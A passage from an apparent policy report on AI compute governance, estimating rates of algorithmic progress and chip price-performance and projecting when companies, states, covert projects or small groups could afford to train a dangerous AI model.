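| MIRI | Followers, with distillation and post-training | 16–60x | 2–200x |
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and text, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x |

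The low figure from Patel and Han doesn't refute the higher ones. They left out post-training and synthetic data generated by other models, and they tested on fairly easy questions. Their models were also tiny, trained at a scale of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about nine hours. Some improvements may only help in much larger models.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 study implied that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that progress experimentally. They removed modern improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. A small modern Transformer was only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the older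 design that processes text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then trained both designs at several sizes, and the gap widened as the models got better. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times the Transformer's compute to reach a stricter one. If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gap becomes 352x. At that scale, a better rule for dividing compute between network size and data contributes another 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x. Multiplying these gives a total gain of about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only 20x.

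As Epoch AI notes, the LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend far beyond that to get those large gains. A small error in the slope would change the result a lot. They also ran no experiments on the effect of better data, and their account leaves out post-training.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested individual methods in models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. In the table below, a value of 2 means that a method halves the compute needed to match the unmodified model, and a value below 1 means that it makes training less efficient.

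| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embedding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two attention methods save memory or calculation when a model relates words to one another. They harmed the smaller model but made little difference to the larger one, as expected of methods designed for very large models. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* also mentions that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale. But Sanderson and colleagues did not test a model large enough for either method to help. The combined gain from the methods they call independent of compute also fell, from 3.5x to 1.8x, when the model roughly doubled in size. Two model sizes are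 too few to establish either trend.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that controls on chips can slow progress but can't stop it, since some improvements work on any budget. Josephson, one of the co-authors, puts more weight on the large-scale methods in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He thinks they account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Tom Davidson, who studies how automated research might speed up AI, answers that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer teams can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that what the leading companies call a small experiment may take hundreds of H100s.

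Even an actor with few chips could get nearly all the benefit of the Transformer, which makes this evidence less reassuring. The small group with $10 million and 330 H100s could perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in three months, nearly 80,000 times the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiments and about 60 times the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate their large gains. The group would miss out only on future methods that need still larger runs to be worthwhile, and it would struggle to discover such methods itself. A covert project with 100,000 H100s could perform more than 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time and would hardly be at a disadvantage.

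Better data could even favour the small group. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting text helps small models most, because they have much less room for useless material than large models do.

### Sudden jumps and new methods

Some discoveries are worth several years of ordinary progress, which an average rate does not show. The Transformer is the best-known example, although estimates of its value depend on the scale of compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that the 2024 study put the gain over the LSTM at 60x, and their own estimate for 2017 compute budgets is 77x. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20x to 50x by comparing published translation systems. At the usual rate of 3x a year, a 60x gain equals almost four years of progress.

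Jumps of this size are rare. Josephson quotes Amodei as saying that companies often find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and once in a while 10x. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found mostly small improvements in older areas of algorithms research, and they formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. The historical averages already include the Transformer, so a planner who adds another jump of that size should treat it as a possible extra discovery rather than an expected one.

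A government may also fail to notice a jump when it happens. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so small experiments would have understated it. The next important method could look mediocre until someone tests it with a lot of compute. That would give a large company a head start but leave outside observers with little warning.

Nobody knows whether some undiscovered method could reach the danger level with thousands of times less compute. Humans are some evidence that one could, since they learn to reason after hearing and reading far fewer words than the trillions in a modern training set. But this shows only that learning from less data is possible, not that a computer could do it with less calculation. Ho argues that if such methods were easy to find, researchers would probably have found them by now. Barnett considers a radically more efficient method speculative, but thinks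 its discovery would be almost impossible to reverse and could make compute thresholds obsolete.

Automated research could make such a discovery more likely. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much efficiency improves when the total amount of research doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each improvement helps AI systems make the next one faster, and progress accelerates, but if it less than doubles, the process fades out. Existing estimates range from below this threshold to above it, and they don't account for the possibility that many gains require larger training runs. Ho leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold the process back, but he gives about a 15% chance of roughly five orders of magnitude of progress in a year once AI research is automated.

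### Which rate to use for which actor

The rate depends first on whether anyone has already built a model at the danger level. If no one has, there is no such model to distil, and the relevant rate is the leading developers' rate. A company, a state outside any agreement and a covert project with 100,000 chips all have enough compute to benefit from large-scale methods, so 6x a year is a reasonable central figure for them, assuming the covert project can still read most of the world's research. For a small group, 3x is more suitable, because some new methods will not work on its budget.

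Once a dangerous model exists and others can train on its answers, the higher catch-up rates apply to everyone, including the small group. Scher's 20x is a sensible figure for the first year, but for later years 10x better fits the slower fall after GPT-4.

| Situation | Central rate | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous model exists: company, outside state or covert project | 6x | 3x | 10x |
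| No dangerous model exists: small group | 3x | 1.6x | 6x |
| A dangerous model exists and others can learn from it: any follower | 20x in the first year, then 10x | 3x | 60x in the first year, then 20x |

These figures are judgements based on weak evidence, and they cover only algorithms and data, not the additional effect of cheaper chips. A projection over more than about five years should also include a case in which the rate drops to 3x or less, since no one has shown that the recent pace can last that long. A government that accepts only a 5% chance of failure needs measures that work in the fast case as well as at the central rates. It should also plan its response to the announcement of a method that cuts the compute needed by another factor of 60.

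## Estimating how fast chips get cheaper and spread

Cheaper chips multiply the effect of better algorithms. If the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls 6x a year and the price of an operation falls 1.3x a year, the cost of reaching that capability falls 7.8x a year. Chips get cheaper more slowly than algorithms improve, but their progress is better measured because chips have prices and published speeds.

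### What a dollar of chips buys

Hardware price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys. Researchers track it by dividing each chip's speed by its inflation-adjusted price and comparing chips from different years. The result depends on which speed and which price they use. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses the theoretical peak speed on 32-bit numbers. This makes old and new chips comparable, but it understates how fast new chips can train models, because developers now train in less precise formats.

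Epoch AI instead multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long scores no higher. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the speed of all the AI chips sold and divides it by the total spent on them. By this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% range from 36% to 66%.

Estimates over longer periods are lower. In Epoch AI's hardware database, leading chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year.

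The 49% figure comes from only three years of very uneven progress. Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One longer comparison supports the higher figure: Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 from 2016, an improvement of about 1.5x a year. But that compares just two flagship chips, and part of the improvement came from adding special circuits for AI arithmetic, which the P100 lacked. Engineers can't repeat that gain. A planner can reasonably use 1.3x a year as the central rate and 1.5x as the fast case.

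Prices also differ greatly between buyers. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 and its H100 price of $26,000. It covers only chips, not servers, networking or buildings.

| Chip | Main buyers | Speed per dollar (H100 = 1) | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Chinese companies | 0.32 | $81,000 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | Cloud and AI companies | 1.00 | $26,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | Cloud and AI companies | 1.76 | $15,000 |
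| Amazon Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 | $6,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 | $4,400 |

Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only their manufacturing partners, so they avoid Nvidia's high margin. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules, and H20 buyers paid about three times as much for a given speed as H100 buyers. The most expensive chip in the table costs 18 times as much per H100e as the cheapest, which equals eleven years of progress at 1.3x a year. A particular actor's costs can therefore depend more on which chips it can get than on how fast chips get cheaper.

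### The shortage of 2026

Shortages can reverse the trend for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reported that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% so far that year. If the increase lasts all year, a renter who expected the usual 1.3x fall will get about 40% less computing per dollar than planned, equivalent to losing two years of the usual price declines.

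One cause was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package with an AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, its share of the cost of a chip's components grew from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. The companies that make it also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and Epoch AI notes that demand from AI pushed up prices in those industries too. The think tank IFP, which argues for keeping advanced chips out of China, reports growing order backlogs for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and for Rubin, the next generation.

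The trend in purchase prices is less clear, because Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and uses one representative price for most chips. Whatever the trend, a shortage does little to hinder an actor that already owns its chips.

### Prices, chips and buildings

Cheaper computing, more chips and more data centres are separate trends that move at different rates and cause different problems, though people often treat them as one. As computing gets cheaper, more actors can afford a training run. A larger stock of chips means more could go missing, and inspectors have more work if those chips are in more buildings.

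The world's stock of AI computing capacity grows much faster than price-performance because companies also spend more each year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70%. The capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

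The number of data centres may have grown far less than the stock of chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. This record has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened. That is about 3.3x a year, slightly faster than the stock has grown. If all data centres had expanded at that rate, the world would need no more of them than before to house its chips. But nobody has a full count, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that the large sites in Epoch's data-centre database contain only a minority of the world's AI compute.

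Chips also spread as they age. The median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. The H100 came out in 2022, so it is now reaching that age. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 890,000 H100s in 2023. Their owners will have less use for them in frontier training, but most of the chips should still work. If 1% of the 890,000 went to unknown buyers, those 8,900 chips could repeat GPT-4's training computation in about three months.

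### Who has the chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with a combined speed of about 20 million H100e. Installation takes months, so Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100e were running by then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that these totals use rated speeds, leave out smaller chipmakers and still count retired chips. Most of its individual estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

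The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, which is close to the later estimate. He expected 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else still had almost 6 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly 60 times the compute of a covert project with 100,000 H100e.

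Many owners rent their chips to others, so the main users are a different group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
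| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Together, the five companies used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running stock if that stock was 16 million H100e. Rules that applied only to them would therefore not cover most of the world's AI chips.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave China 15%, but its dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity. Chinese companies own just over 5% by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips. Adding the 660,000 H100e that smugglers probably brought in raises their share to about 9%, close to the customs estimate.

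China's sites are also smaller. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

### How long chips can keep improving

Energy efficiency, the computation a chip performs per unit of electricity, has the clearest physical limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that it rose 1.34x a year in leading clusters, almost entirely because of better chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for leading chips. Epoch AI's 2026 overview also gives 40% a year, but its doubling time of 2.7 years implies only 29%. The true rate is probably between 1.3x and 1.4x a year.

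Nearly all chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. It loses energy when transistors switch, when current meets resistance in the wires, and when current leaks through transistors that are off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses these losses to estimate that CMOS chips could become roughly 200 times more energy-efficient than they were in 2023. If efficiency improves 1.34x a year, chips would reach that limit around 2041. Another technology could have a different limit, but none is ready to replace CMOS.

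Inspectors who look for unusual electricity use would find large clusters much harder to detect well before chips reach the CMOS limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 130 megawatts. If energy efficiency improves 1.34x a year, a cluster of the same speed would draw 7 megawatts after ten years and about 0.65 megawatts at the CMOS limit, as much as some 540 American households use.

Memory could slow progress sooner. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* finds that chip speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data) doubled every four. At those rates, speed grows about 20-fold in a decade and memory less than sixfold, so chips spend more time waiting for data. Chip designers have recently put more effort into this problem. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on links between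 chips, grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x.

Shorter number formats offer little further gain. Developers have gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

Factory capacity limits how many chips are made more than how fast each one is. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and manufacturers will build more only if they expect demand to last. Dean estimates that in 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines, so chipmakers could make more AI chips by taking capacity from other products. He expects that to get harder after 2027, when growth in chip output would slow from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. Money is another constraint. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and doubts that it can keep growing this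 fast unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Growth in the world's stock of AI chips will therefore probably slow before improvement in their price-performance does.

### Three paths to 2050

A plan that runs for decades needs to allow for a range of possible chip prices. The price paths below start from the GB200's $15,000 per H100e at the end of 2025. The growth rates are judgements, and the prices are in 2025 dollars and cover only the chips.

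| Path | Yearly gain in price-performance | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2x to 2030, then 1.1x | $6,000 | $2,300 | $900 |
| Middle | 1.3x to 2040, then 1.1x | $4,000 | $290 | $110 |
| High | 1.5x to 2030, then 1.3x | $2,000 | $140 | $10 |

On the low path, memory and factory costs slow chip improvement within a few years. The middle path continues the long-run trend until about the time CMOS chips would reach their energy limit. After that, prices keep falling, but slowly, because manufacturers can keep using factories they have already paid for.

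The high path requires a new technology or much cheaper manufacturing. Electricity would also cost more than the chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of power for an H100 costs about $3,600, far less than the chip. At the CMOS limit, electricity for the same computation would cost about $18, and the chip would cost $10.

By 2050, chips are about 90 times cheaper on the high path than on the low one. Algorithms improving 6x a year would make the same difference in two and a half years, so uncertainty about chips matters most if algorithmic progress slows down.

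### Limits in chips, dollars and H100e

A government that wants to restrict clusters has to choose a unit, and the choice determines how the rule ages. Suppose it allows clusters of up to 1,000 H100s, or sets an equivalent limit in dollars or H100e. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites a 1.38x yearly gain in 16-bit speed for AI chips in general. With that gain, and price-performance rising 1.3x a year, the limits change as follows over ten years:

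| Limit | Speed allowed after ten years | Cost of a cluster at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 25 times as high | Depends on the price of each chip |
| A fixed sum of money | 14 times as high | Unchanged |
| 1,000 H100e | Unchanged | A fourteenth as much |

A limit on the number of chips is simple for inspectors to check, but it becomes outdated faster than other limits. Speed per chip in the leading clusters grew 1.6x a year. At that rate, the same number of chips would allow 110 times as much computing after ten years.

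A limit in dollars affects roughly the same class of large buyers each year, but it allows them more computing power as chips get cheaper. It is also uneven, since Google can get over three times as much computing speed per dollar from its own chips as a buyer of the GB200 can. A chip shortage makes the limit stricter by raising prices, even if no one decided to tighten it.

Only the limit in H100e holds computing speed constant, but more people can afford to reach it each year. The chips for a cluster of 1,000 H100e cost about $15 million today and would cost $1.1 million in ten years, so the rule would eventually cover ordinary businesses and university departments. Lowering the limit to keep up with better algorithms would bring them under the rule sooner.

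### When gaming cards begin to matter

In January 2025, Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, at $1,999. In the mode developers usually use for training, its peak speed is about a fifth of an H100's. Five of them therefore provide about the same peak speed as an H100 for about $10,000, which is less than the GB200 costs for that speed.

AI companies still prefer data-centre chips because a large model has to run across many chips that constantly exchange data. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and lacks the fast links that connect data-centre chips. A training run that needs 20,000 H100e would take at least 100,000 of these cards, and in practice many more because of the slow connections, so the buyer would attract attention.

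Gaming cards become a serious concern once a few hundred of them are enough to train a dangerous model. If a model needed only 100 H100e, someone could try to train it on 500 cards for about $1 million. An animation studio or a chain of gaming cafés might place an order that size. If the requirement is 20,000 H100e today, it would fall to 100 in about three years if it dropped by a factor of 6 each year, or about five years if it dropped by a factor of 3, even if cards got no faster.

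Faster cards also make it harder to write a rule that doesn't affect consumers. If gaming cards follow the middle path, a $2,000 card will match an H100 around 2031, and any restriction on chips of that speed will apply to home computers. The speed threshold in the October 2023 US export rules already covered the RTX 4090, the fastest gaming card at the time.

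## Projecting when each actor can afford a dangerous model

An actor can train a dangerous model once it has as much compute as the model needs. Better algorithms reduce what the model needs, and cheaper chips increase what a budget buys. If both trends continue, the gap closes by a constant factor each year, and the date follows from two logarithms:

*years until training can start = log(compute needed today ÷ compute available today) ÷ log(yearly factor)*

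For an actor with a fixed number of chips, the yearly factor is the rate of algorithmic progress alone, for example 6x. For an actor with a fixed budget, the factor also includes the fall in chip prices. If prices fall by 1.3x a year, the factor rises to 7.8x.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the route from money to a capable model into two steps. Money buys compute, and compute yields performance:

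*performance = f_a(f_h(money spent))*

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on hardware price-performance, while f_a converts operations into performance and depends on algorithms. Both functions rise over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given sum also buys more performance each year, so the largest spenders' models improve too (the performance effect). With costs falling 7.8-fold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $16 million in two years. A company that still spends $1 billion then will get performance that would cost $61 billion today.

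Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large developer reaches a given capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the other two have much better models. A dangerous capability would probably spread in the same order, so governments would have some time between when it first appears and when careless or hostile actors get it.

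In practice, the largest developers have raised their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021, mostly by the largest spenders, which widened their lead. These companies also share less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023.

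### Whether the followers catch up

The leaders stay ahead in this account unless performance hits a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys almost no advantage at that task. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models in general will converge in a similar way. They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.57x a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4x a year and algorithms that improve 2.8x, and a scaling law gives each model's error in predicting text:

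*error = 1,070 × (effective compute)^−0.155 + 1.7*

Effective compute counts algorithmic improvements as if they were extra operations. Error can't fall below 1.7 however much effective compute a developer uses, and the part above 1.7 shrinks towards zero for both developers. If both start at $1,000, the leader's advantage in error peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader then spends 336,000 times as much. With a smaller exponent from an older scaling law, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

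The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that commercial models that are cheap to run had nearly caught up with the best ones on a difficult exam-style benchmark, but some of those cheap models may have been expensive to train. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or widen. They also doubt that their formula will hold for models that learn from their own output or by trial and error, because it describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text.

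A year later, members of the same MIT group concluded that convergence depends on what one measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and cares how often it is right. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so cheaper models eventually come close to the best. The other wants the AI to complete ever longer tasks without help, and on that measure a leader with faster-growing compute can stay ahead indefinitely.

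Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, as long as performance never falls as compute rises. On a measure with no upper limit, assuming reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, from 3.97 to 4.13 as compute rises from 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

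METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that ten times more training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer. If a leader had 100 times a follower's training compute, its model would therefore have a time horizon about eight times as long.

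The choice of measure can also make a large difference in reliability look small. A model that is right 99.9% of the time scores only 0.9 percentage points higher than one that is right 99% of the time, but makes a tenth as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times more compute, so someone who needs very high reliability will keep seeing a large gap between the leader and everyone else.

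None of this changes when a follower reaches a fixed capability that a government wants to prevent. Convergence does matter for Heim's hope that defenders can stay ahead, for instance by using better models to repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. If everyone has similar models, defenders can still run more copies, but they have no better model. Pilz and colleagues add that even a large lead may not help in biology, since a better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

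### A worked projection

Suppose that a model at the danger level takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. Nobody knows the true figure, but this one puts the danger level within reach of the biggest companies, because it is less than half the 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP that *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) projected for a frontier training run in 2027.

Now take someone who owns sixteen H100s, which cost about $480,000 at $30,000 each. At 40% utilisation, they perform this many operations in a year:

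*16 chips × 990 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds = 2 × 10²³ FLOP*

The model needs 5,000 times as much compute as the owner has. If the compute needed falls 3x a year, the owner has to wait log(5,000) ÷ log(3), or 7.8 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and actors. For the two budgets, it assumes that buyers wait until their money buys enough chips and that price-performance rises 1.3x a year. The $10 million budget belongs to the small group described earlier.

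| Yearly fall in compute needed | 16 H100s | $480,000 budget | $10 million budget | 100,000 hidden H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 47 years | 19 years | 12 years | No wait |
| 3x | 7.8 years | 6.3 years | 4.0 years | No wait |
| 6x | 4.8 years | 4.1 years | 2.7 years | No wait |
| 60x | 2.1 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | No wait |

Cheaper chips matter most when algorithms improve slowly. They shorten the wait from 47 years to 19 if algorithms improve 1.2x a year, but by only about two months at 60x. The 60x rate applies only to followers of an existing dangerous model, and it is unlikely to last. At the more cautious rates of 20x in the first year and 10x a year after that, the owner of sixteen H100s waits 3.4 years.

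These are the times until training can start, and the training itself takes another year. A longer run would need fewer chips, but it would tie them up while better algorithms appeared. For a fixed set of chips, the run length that gives the earliest finish is 1 ÷ ln(yearly factor) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about eleven months at 3x a year and under seven months at 6x, so longer runs are of limited use to an actor with few chips.

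A covert project with 100,000 H100e already has enough chips to train the model. At 40% utilisation they perform 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so training would take less than ten months. A state outside any agreement would need 97 days with 300,000 H100e, or 18 days with 1.6 million, if it could connect all its chips and keep them working at that rate. A company with 5 million would need six days under the same assumptions. The time these actors need depends on whether inspectors find the project, suppliers cut it off or the law stops it, and hardly at all on the price of compute.

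If the danger level were higher, at 10²⁹ FLOP, the covert project would be short by a factor of 80 and would have to wait about two and a half years, with progress of 6x a year. A large state could probably close that gap by spending more. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a unified national project could bring forward a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP from the end of the decade to the end of 2027.

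The same calculation shows how much hidden compute a government could tolerate. Today, 80,000 H100e are enough to train the model in a year. If the compute needed falls 6x a year, then three years from now 370 will be enough. An inspection system that misses 1,000 H100e would be adequate now but not then.

Scharre calculated that a country cut off from all chip improvements after 2020 would pay about ten times as much as others for a given amount of compute by 2027. It could still match a frontier model only two or three years later, because algorithms would keep improving. The calculation assumed perfect export controls, but smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of H100e into China.

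### How fast a covert project could improve its own algorithms

So far, we have assumed that every actor gets better algorithms without doing its own research. That is reasonable while researchers publish their work, but if governments restricted research, a covert project might have to make its own discoveries. It would then need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run.

Whitfill and colleagues include this dependence in a forecast for the AI industry. They borrow an equation that economists use to describe how research produces new ideas:

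*yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms get better, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. In the long run, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to that of E. If E stops growing, algorithmic progress continues but keeps slowing.

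Whitfill and colleagues conclude that if a developer's compute grows half as fast, its models' time horizon also grows half as fast. OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, a model that completes month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. If the equation also includes human researchers, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

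To check part of the theory, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute at nearly the same rate in both, as the theory predicts, though they don't consider two families decisive. Newer data from METR is harder to reconcile with their premise that time horizons double steadily, every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, before a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The theory is consistent with this faster doubling only if compute for research also grew faster.

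The theory also assumes that automated research won't make algorithms improve rapidly without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast would no longer apply if it did.

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, applies similar reasoning to a covert project. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives his own account of it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He writes that the forecasters calculate that hidden compute would take more than a decade to produce an AI able to improve itself rapidly and give its owner a decisive military advantage.

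The goal explains part of the difference from the worked example. With 500,000 H100e, the covert project could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two months, but a decisive advantage presumably takes much more. If it took a run of 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms, the project would need about 160 times the 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP it could perform in a year. If the compute needed fell 6x a year, that gap would close in less than three years. The wait would exceed a decade only if the compute needed fell by less than 1.7x a year.

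A project that depended on its own research might be that slow. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that a project with 1/200 of the compute for experiments improves its algorithms at about 1/14 of the speed. If the open projects improve their algorithms 6x a year, the covert project improves its own by only 1.14x in the first year, and by less later. At 1.14x a year, it would take 40 years to close the gap. This value of λ is a guess, and a lower one would help the covert project.

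The two methods therefore differ on whether algorithms keep improving regardless of what the covert project does. The single-run method assumes that they do and that the project can use every improvement. The AI Futures Project also expects algorithms to spread to covert projects, and its plan requires AI research to be public. But it expects governments to slow algorithmic progress everywhere and let the open projects advance mainly by adding chips, which the covert project can't copy. Its estimate of more than a decade depends on that policy, so the single-run method is the better guide if governments don't adopt it.

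Commenters on *AI 2040* disagreed about whether the scenario's policy would be enough. One expected researchers who communicate freely to find an algorithm that makes an AI superhumanly capable on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, though that would hardly hold back a covert project with 500,000 H100e.

### How earlier projections turned out

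Ajeya Cotra's draft report on "biological anchors" (2020) is the best-known early attempt to combine these trends. She estimated the compute needed for a transformative AI system from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, then estimated when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. She assumed better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, an improvement of 1.3x to 1.4x a year. Most later estimates are 3x a year or more. At her rate, the owner of sixteen H100s would wait 25 to 37 years to have enough compute for a dangerous model, compared with under eight years at 3x.

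Scharre's projection, published in March 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, came closer on the size of training runs. He expected a frontier run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the database of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, so he was only slightly early.

He underestimated how fast older capabilities would become cheap. Assuming algorithmic progress of 2.7x a year, he estimated the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 at $50 million in 2022, $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. Algorithmic progress at that rate would have cut the compute needed about tenfold between March 2023 and July 2025. Aaron Scher's measurements of followers, which include distillation and better post-training, imply a cut of about 150-fold for models at GPT-4's level.

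Scharre warned that his rate might be wrong because he treated algorithmic progress as independent of compute. If compute growth slowed, researchers might put more effort into algorithms and improve them faster. Alternatively, they might improve them more slowly because they had less compute for experiments, as in the theory of Whitfill and colleagues.

Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its conservative scenario gives about 10 by the start of 2027, and its aggressive scenario gives about 80. Checking these figures will take some guesswork, because developers often keep their training compute secret.

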